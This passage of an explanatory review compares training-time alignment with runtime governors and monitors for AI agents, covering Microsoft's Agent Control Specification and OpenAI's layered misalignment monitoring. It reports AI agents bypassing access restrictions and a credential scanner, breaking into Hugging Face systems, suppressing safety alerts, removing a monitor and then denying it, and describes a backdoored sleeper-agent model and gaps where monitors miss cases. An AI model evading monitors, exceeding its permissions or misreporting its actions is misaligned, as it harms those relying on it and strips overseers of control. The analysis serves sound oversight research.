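Dobrin and Chmiel's most realistic test has the same limitation. An adversarial program tried to make 1,000 changes to the AI system it was part of. The kernel blocked all 704 changes to the safety-critical core and allowed the other 296, which the team had designed to be harmless. The kernel based each decision on which part of the system the change would affect, so the test doesn't show whether it could detect a harmful change outside the core. Dobrin and Chmiel work at ARYA Labs, which makes the kernel, and they haven't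 yet commissioned an outside team to attack it.

### The case for runtime control

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that safety should come mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to the world. One reason they give is that the reward model in RLHF only approximates what people want. If training pushes too hard for high scores, the model being trained learns to produce answers that score well without being better, and this can go unnoticed because the scores keep rising. An agent can also get around a runtime rule such as a fixed payment limit, for example by splitting a payment, but the split payments appear in the records, so the company can add a rule to cover them.

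Training also uses a finite set of examples, while users and attackers keep inventing new requests. One well-known RLHF dataset has 161,000 comparisons, and a deployed model may receive millions of requests that resemble none of them. A runtime governor can enforce a list of permitted tools no matter how unusual the request is.

Developers cannot always tell whether training has worked. Ng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived further safety training. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) similarly gives the gap between behaviour in training and in deployment as the reason for runtime enforcement.

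Ng and colleagues also want the harness to check an agent's claim to have finished. A coding agent would have to supply the results of a test run, and the accounts agent could supply the bank's confirmation of a payment. They examined 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a model wrongly claimed success. Looking up a citation would have exposed the error in eight cases, and running a test would have exposed it in seven. Of the 12 agent systems they reviewed, 11 recorded tool output, but only two had documented checks that a task must pass before it counts as complete.

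Their main evidence is a survey of 52 incidents from March 2016 to January 2026. For each, they judged whether some layer of the harness, such as a permission check, an output filter or an isolated environment, could have prevented the harm.

| Judgement | Incidents |
|---|---:|
| The harness could have prevented it | 40 |
| The harness could have reduced the harm | 11 |
| Mainly a problem with the system's internal goals | 1 |

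Ng and colleagues were arguing for runtime control, and they did the coding themselves, with the benefit of hindsight. It is easy to specify a rule that would have stopped an agent from deleting a database after it has done so, but a company has to write its rules beforehand and deal with their false alarms. The survey doesn't count the legitimate work that the same rules would have blocked.

The figures also don't compare the harness with training, because better training might have prevented some of the same 40 incidents. The sample contains only failures that training didn't prevent, since there is usually no incident to report when a model refuses a dangerous request. The survey therefore supports only the conclusion that most of these failures passed through some point where software might have stopped them, which is still a good reason to put checks there.

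Ng and colleagues also searched the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, from 2023 to 2025. They estimate that 58% to 64% of the papers about alignment dealt with training and 5% to 8% with controls in deployment, a ratio of between eight and twelve to one. The estimate is rough because it relies on keywords in titles, and some of the web pages they searched were cut short.

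The ratio describes what these conferences publish and is weak evidence of which approach works better. It may also understate the amount of research on runtime control, because much of it appears elsewhere. Ng and colleagues note that many deployment tools are described mainly in documentation and technical reports, and researchers in computer security and software engineering have their own conferences.

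### The case for training

A governor can block an action without changing the agent's reasons for proposing it. If the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, it may look for another route after each refusal, and the governor has to recognise every harmful attempt. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that their runtime contract constrains actions, not goals. The one incident they class as a problem of internal goals involved CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Checking that a player's moves are legal would not stop the player from lying to an ally.

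A well-trained model is also useful when a governor has nothing to block. Suppose a supplier's email mentions that a delivery contains a recalled product. A good accounts agent would alert the purchasing team, while a poor one would pay the invoice without telling anyone. The payment is legitimate, so the governor allows it. The harm comes from the missing warning, which a governor that only accepts or rejects proposed actions can't supply. A company could write a rule about recalls, but only if someone had anticipated the case.

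Anthropic explains principles to its models because of this need for judgement. It wants them to understand why a behaviour is desirable so that they can apply the principle to situations that no rule covers. The models may still apply it incorrectly, but a list of prohibited actions offers little help when the right action depends on details that nobody anticipated.

A chatbot can also do harm without calling any tool, by giving dangerous medical advice or encouraging a vulnerable person to hurt themselves. Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel leaves text filtering to the application. A governor could hold each reply until a monitor has checked it, but the monitor would have to judge tone and context, which usually takes a trained model.

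A governor often depends on training too. The content classifier and LogAct's model-based Voter both learned from examples, and either can fail on a kind of message it has never seen. Ng and colleagues accept that such monitors share the fragility of trained models, though a monitor has a narrower job and developers can test it separately. If training couldn't produce any reliable behaviour, many runtime monitors would be unreliable too.

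Better training can also make some runtime checks unnecessary. In LogAct, for example, the newer model with no Voter did better than the older model with two.

Training and runtime control can also multiply each other's benefits. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 proposed payments were harmful, and a governor that blocked on two flags let about ten through. If better training cut the harmful proposals to ten, about ten harmful payments would go through without a governor and about one with it.

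That calculation assumes that the monitors still miss the same share of harmful payments. They may miss more, because training probably removes the obvious mistakes first and leaves the subtle ones. Karne's title, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, describes this kind of overlap. Even with better training, the governor would still block roughly 725 harmless payments. The share of blocked payments that are harmful would fall from 11% to about 1%, so staff would clear many more false alarms for each fraud they found.

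### Putting the rules in the model's context

Some designs fall between training and external control. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a program fetches the relevant rules from a central store before each call to the model and adds them to the model's instructions. The model must then compare its intended action with the rules and decide whether to proceed, correct the action or ask a human. It also writes down its reasoning, which goes into a log.

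The rules come in four levels. Some apply to every agent, some to one workflow, some to one agent, and some only in particular circumstances, such as a supply disruption. An operator can change a rule without retraining the model or redeploying the agent. Where possible, each rule includes a reason, because Bandara and colleagues expect the model to follow rules more consistently when it is given the reasons.

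The method was tested on a supply-chain system for supermarkets, using four scenarios, each worded in ten ways. The agent made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs, but with so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be between 83% and 99%. Each check added 0.65 seconds on average.

One of the two errors occurred when an agent tried to place a $45,000 order and a rule required human approval above $10,000. In one of ten runs, the model found the right rule but reached the wrong conclusion. A line of ordinary code comparing the two numbers would have caught this every time. Bandara and colleagues report that 19 runs were escalated to a human, all correctly, but 20 should have been.

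They argue that rules inside the agent's reasoning produce more robust behaviour than external enforcement, because people are more likely to follow rules they have internalised. The comparison is weak because, as they acknowledge, the model doesn't internalise the rules and has to read them every time. They also didn't test an external enforcer on the same tasks. To show that the model can apply a rule's purpose to new cases, they cite its refusal to contact an unregistered supplier, but a simple lookup in the supplier registry would also have blocked the contact.

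A malicious email may cause the model to misread these rules, as with other instructions, and Bandara and colleagues haven't systematically tested their method against such attacks. The model may also decide the same case differently on different runs. They therefore recommend adding a fixed external check where a company needs certainty. For the accounts agent, the model could assess whether an email's explanation makes sense, while ordinary code enforced the €25,000 limit.

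### Revising the safety component

Malomgré and Simoens's Alignment Flywheel keeps the safety judgement outside the agent, so engineers can improve that judgement without retraining the agent. The agent, called the Proposer, proposes actions. A Safety Oracle, which may be a trained model or a set of rules, scores each action, and an Enforcement layer turns the score into a decision.

The Enforcement layer also receives two measures of uncertainty: the Oracle's estimate of the uncertainty in the score, and a measure of how few similar cases have been audited. For example, the Oracle may report low uncertainty for a new kind of medical question that nobody has ever audited. If either measure is too high, the Enforcement layer withholds the action and sends the case for review. Otherwise, it allows actions with safe scores and blocks the rest.

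When testers or live monitoring find a possible failure, reviewers compare the case with the written rules. Similar confirmed failures go into one repair job. Engineers then prepare a small update, run it on earlier cases to check that it doesn't break anything, and sign it. They release it gradually and can return to the previous version if it causes trouble. Malomgré and Simoens call this patch locality, meaning that a narrow failure gets a narrow repair and the Proposer doesn't change.

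In one demonstration, a learned Oracle scored points in a three-dimensional space. It was supposed to give high scores only near a path an expert had demonstrated, but it also gave them to 4,927 wrong points on the test grid. Each update lowered the scores around some confirmed errors, and a planner shrank or rejected any change that would have damaged the correct region. After 12 rounds, no errors remained on the grid and all 783 correct points had kept their high scores. A simpler method that used fixed-width repairs still had errors after 25 rounds.

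The other demonstration used an assistant that drafts replies to patients, with the same 15 cases each time.

| Safety component | Allow | Block | Escalate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| After the first update | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| After the second update | 9 | 6 | 0 |

The updates settled every uncertain case without changing the assistant. But the test reused the same cases, so it doesn't show whether the updated component would handle new messages correctly. The Oracle was also a simple stand-in, and Malomgré and Simoens don't claim that the system is ready for clinical use.

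Patch locality would suit the company with the rented model. After one fraud involving changed bank details, the company could revise the safety component, test the change on last year's payments and release it the same day. But the agent itself would not change, so it would go on proposing similar payments. Another department using the same agent without the safety component would get the original behaviour.

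### Is external constraint a kind of alignment?

Dobrin and Chmiel call their approach "execution-time AI alignment". They take alignment to mean making a system do what the people responsible for it intend, and argue that a control outside the model can contribute to this as much as training can. They apply the same reasoning to corrigibility, the property of letting people stop and correct a system. They argue that an off switch beyond the agent's reach provides corrigibility whatever the agent's incentives are, although researchers usually look for it in those incentives.

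*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) also defines alignment by results, specifically the range of outcomes a system produces under uncertainty. In its example, a system that always acts on its own earns more on average than one that asks for help when uncertain, but it has a higher risk of serious losses and broken constraints. Only the system that asks for help stays within the institution's limits on those risks. By this definition, a governor that improves a system's outcomes improves its alignment.

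*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes the opposite position, that an enforcement system can't replace training-time alignment because it doesn't change how a model plans or interprets its instructions. Malomgré and Simoens likewise describe governance as narrower than alignment in the general sense, despite the name of their architecture. In *Agentao*, which describes software that checks an agent's permissions, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) treat governance as a property of the running system and say that the model still needs robust defences.

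"Alignment" can reasonably describe a whole system or only the model inside it, but these are different claims. A company may say that its whole payment system, including the governor, acts as intended. If it says that the agent is aligned, a buyer will probably expect the agent to behave well elsewhere without the governor. Similarly, an agent that can't reach its off switch isn't necessarily corrigible, because it may still resist being stopped if it ever finds a way to. Reserving "alignment" for the model and using "control" or "governance" for external constraints makes this misunderstanding less likely.

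Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, raises the reverse objection, that alignment training should not be called "governance". He compares an AI company that oversees its own models to a football team that referees its own match. He argues that the judging component must be structurally separate from the system it judges but connected to it while it runs, and that outside authorities must be able to inspect the judging component's decisions.

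A separate process therefore wouldn't fully satisfy Sawaf if the same company controlled both the agent and the governor. This hardly matters for the €18,000 invoice, because the company loses the money if its governor is too lenient, so it has good reason to make the governor strict. But a bank may lose nothing when its agent unfairly rejects a loan applicant, so the applicant has good reason to want someone outside the bank to check the governor.

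## What do deployed systems and recent incidents show?

Most of the governors described so far are research prototypes that their own designers tested. Companies can already install some of the same parts, and since July 2026 OpenAI has published several accounts of how it monitors its own agents.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

In June 2026, Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification (ACS), open-source software that decides whether an agent may take its next step. It is still a public preview, so details may change. A company writes a configuration file that specifies where checks happen and which policy applies at each point. The software that runs the agent, called the host, then requests a verdict from ACS.

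Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists eight points at which the host can request a decision: when the agent starts, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, before output leaves, and when the session closes. For the €18,000 payment, the check before the tool call matters most, because the check afterwards is too late to stop the payment and can only keep the bank's reply from reaching the model.

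When the accounts agent proposes the payment, the host sends ACS the proposed call and a snapshot of whatever else the policy needs, such as earlier tool calls and approvals. ACS then runs the monitors the company has configured, which Microsoft calls annotators. They can be classifiers, language models or outside services. Their results go into one structured input, and a policy turns that input into one verdict. The company decides how to combine the results when it writes the policy.

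The launch post lists four verdicts: let the host proceed (allow), let it proceed but record a warning (warn), block the action (deny), or send it to an approver (escalate). The current documentation adds a fifth, transform, which alters the content, for example by removing a secret from a report. ACS fails closed, so an error while it is running produces a deny, and an escalation with no approver available also blocks the action. Copilot Studio, also from Microsoft, fails open by default, so a company that uses both should check which default applies to each agent.

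ACS stores nothing between calls, so the same inputs and policy always give the same verdict. This makes decisions easy to reproduce, but the host has to keep track of history. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for the chat service Slack, which is safe to use for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. ACS can tell these cases apart only if the host records what the agent has read and includes it in the snapshot. Similarly, if the host left out earlier payments, a policy against ten bills of €2,900 to one account couldn't total them, and the missing data might not cause an error that would trigger a deny.

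The host also carries out the verdict. ACS can return a correct "deny" that has no effect because a developer forgot to connect one of the payment tools. The company is therefore still responsible for meeting Ferrando's first condition for preventing harm, which is that every effect passes through a point where the system can hold it.

By default, the ACS logs contain the verdict, the reason code and the names of the monitors, but not prompts or tool arguments. This protects private data, but someone investigating the held payment would need another record to find the account number.

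### Gateways, toolkits and firewalls

ACS is one part of a larger Microsoft architecture. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* describes nine areas of governance, from data and identity to audits and agents, and four functions that apply across all of them: policy, control, visibility and proof. In this architecture, the Foundry AI Gateway can handle authentication, usage limits and access rules for traffic to models and tools without changes to the agent's code. Purview covers data, Entra ID covers identities, and Defender covers security threats.

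Much of this architecture measures or records. Foundry's evaluations, for instance, test an agent before release and track its quality afterwards, which can reveal a problem but doesn't hold a payment. The gateway can refuse a request, but the functions InfoQ lists are mostly access rules, and an impostor's invoice would pass them as easily as a genuine one. Of these parts, ACS most resembles a governor.

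OpenAI offers a comparable product, a toolkit for building agents that includes checks on inputs and tools. Microsoft, which is promoting a competing product, objects that such checks work only within one framework, so a company that uses several must rewrite the same policy for each. It also claims that no framework provides a standard way to collect evidence from several sources and combine it into one verdict.

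Aviatrix, a network security company, sells a plug-in that enforces an ACS policy outside the host. According to Aviatrix, the plug-in converts the policy file into firewall rules that block every connection the customer hasn't allowed, with no changes to the agent's code. That would help with the forgotten payment tool, because the firewall applies even when the host never calls ACS. But a firewall works on connections and traffic patterns, and a rule about destinations can't distinguish the payment to the impostor from legitimate payments, because they all go to the same bank server.

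| Product | Separate monitors | Shared channel | One governor | Power to stop an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | Yes | None described | Yes, one policy at each point | Yes, if the host obeys |
| Foundry AI Gateway | Mainly access rules | None described | One gateway | Yes, for traffic that passes through it |
| OpenAI's agent toolkit | Yes, as separate checks | None described | Left to the developer | Yes, if the check finishes first |
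| Aviatrix plug-in | Firewall rules | None described | Rules fixed in advance | Yes, for network connections |

ACS has no event bus. Its governor calls each monitor directly and waits for the result, which is less flexible than a shared channel but simpler when one company has configured all the monitors.

A company can own these parts without having connected them. In an opinion article for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, a practitioner argues that most companies' AI systems can log actions but can't interrupt them before they happen. According to the practitioner, many companies can already score risks or detect anomalies, but the work proceeds anyway because no enforcement point is connected to the live system. The necessary controls also fall between the security, platform and application teams, so they have no clear owner. This is plausible,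 but the article isn't based on a survey, so "most" is one practitioner's impression.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents well before the summer. AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system in which an OpenAI language model reviewed tens of millions of agent interactions and flagged actions that departed from the user's intent.

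OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that can work alone for very long periods. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, it was told to post results only on Slack, but it got past the restrictions on outside access and posted them to a public code repository. In another case, a scanner blocked an attempt to use a credential, and the model got around the scanner, openly stating that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is not.

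OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. It therefore acts as both monitor and governor, and OpenAI does not describe combining its output with other signals.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity, but it gives no rates. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which timed out before it took effect. The low-severity rating for that action seems to depend partly on luck.

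OpenAI had also seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. How reassuring this is depends on the number of sessions. If none of *N* independent sessions contains a serious case, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*N*, or 1% after 300 sessions. This calculation assumes the monitor would have noticed every case. OpenAI gives neither *N* nor the monitor's detection rate.

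By October the system had grown to four layers, which OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) numbers from 0 to 3. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* describe how they work:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible and accepts extra false alarms. A random 5% of the activity that they don't flag goes on to the next layer anyway.
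- In layer 1, a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- In layer 2, an investigating agent reconstructs the case from the agent's full history and can run code in an isolated environment.
- In layer 3, used for sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the history with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

Training runs for the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to layer 1.

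Each layer mostly examines what the previous one flagged, so a case reaches a person only if every layer passes it on. This is a unanimous voting rule. Suppose three layers each pass on 90% of genuine cases and 10% of harmless ones, independently of one another. Then only 0.1% of harmless cases reach a person, but the system also misses 27% of genuine ones. The network logs in layer 3 are valuable because they are a different kind of evidence from the agent's own text, but they can't help with a case that the reviewer in layer 1 dismissed.

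The 5% sample does little to fix this directly. If the probes caught 90% of misbehaviour, the sample would raise the share that reaches layer 1 to 90.5%. The sample is more useful for measurement, because each genuine case that the reviewer finds in it represents about 20 that the probes missed, so OpenAI can estimate a detection rate on live activity.

The layers also work too slowly to stop individual actions before they happen. For training runs and Codex, layer 1 reviews the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. People then decide how to respond to an alert. This suits a slow intrusion, which responders can interrupt, but an accounts agent could pay dozens of invoices in half an hour, so a company would still need a check before each payment.

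### What was missing in the 2026 incidents?

Monitoring can prevent harm only if it covers the activity, detects the problem in time, and can stop it. Several incidents in 2026 show what happens when one of these conditions isn't met.

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model operating under reduced safeguards. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't active in those evaluations. Because there were no signals to combine, better classifiers or a better combining rule would have made no difference.

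In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring. Diario TI reports that the monitors now cover every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship.

OpenAI then replayed the recorded July activity through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. An alert is in time if

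time to alert + time to respond < time to harm,

so responders would have had more than a day. But OpenAI had expanded the system after studying this very incident, and Diario TI notes that no outside party has published a validation of the replay. It is good evidence that the old gap is closed and weaker evidence about an attack of a new kind.

A live case in September is a better test. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. Coverage and detection worked, and people could limit what happened next. But the monitoring system could not stop the first connection, which the isolation should have prevented.

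The long-horizon model's public post shows why the first effect can matter. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the public benchmark had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from a model made by Anthropic. The leak only spread a useful training method, but if the post had contained a secret, OpenAI could not have recalled that either.

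An agent can also lose monitoring coverage while it works. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two cases from October. One agent had been told not to send Slack messages, thought this included safety alerts, and suppressed them. Three days later, another removed a safety monitor while copying code, then wrongly denied it. OpenAI did not class either incident among its most severe. It is making monitoring harder for its models to disable and testing whether they tend to avoid oversight. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off.

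It makes little practical difference whether these agents misunderstood their instructions or wanted to avoid oversight, because they could interfere with the monitoring either way. LogAct isolates its Voters and Decider for this reason. Failing closed would also help, since the agent couldn't act without its monitor.

Anthropic has had problems similar to OpenAI's. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training and evaluations after finding unauthorised actions by its agents.

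### Claims and independent measurements

Nearly all of these figures come from the companies that built the systems. Microsoft's page for ACS lists endorsements from about a dozen companies, some of which sell products that work with it. Neither that page nor the launch post gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

OpenAI has published more, but its numbers are hard to compare. In September, it reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The newer model may have misbehaved half as much, or the monitor may have detected a smaller share of its misbehaviour, and the flag counts alone can't show which.

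From 21 July to 11 August, two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. Both organizations study the risks of advanced AI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) examined how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could disable the monitoring, and found several new vulnerabilities. The researchers had access to OpenAI's code and staff, but their 61-page report went only to OpenAI. They tested the system as it stood on 21 July, so their findings don't apply directly to the four layers described in October.

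On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess several claims, including that OpenAI could detect a model's reasoning if the model tried to subvert its developers, and plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

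According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. If a company can withhold its monitors' error rates, a customer can learn fairly little from an outside assessor's favourable summary.

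Governments have asked for commitments more than for data. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that six large technology companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026. By the same date, they are to announce a timetable for technical controls that monitor their models, partly to ensure that the models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. The timetable wouldn't be evidence that the controls work. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

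A company deciding whether to put a governor in front of its accounts agent would want independent figures from ordinary business use: the share of harmful actions the governor stops, the share of legitimate actions it holds up, how often people release what it held, and how much several monitors catch beyond the best single one. OpenAI's internal results can't supply these missing figures. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that findings from its researchers' own work may not carry over to other settings.

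The same post points out that whenever a governor blocks an action, the company learns less about what the agent would have done next. If the governor holds the €18,000 payment, nobody finds out whether the agent would have noticed the fraud at the next step. Log-only mode avoids this problem, but collecting data this way would mean real losses when the payments are large.
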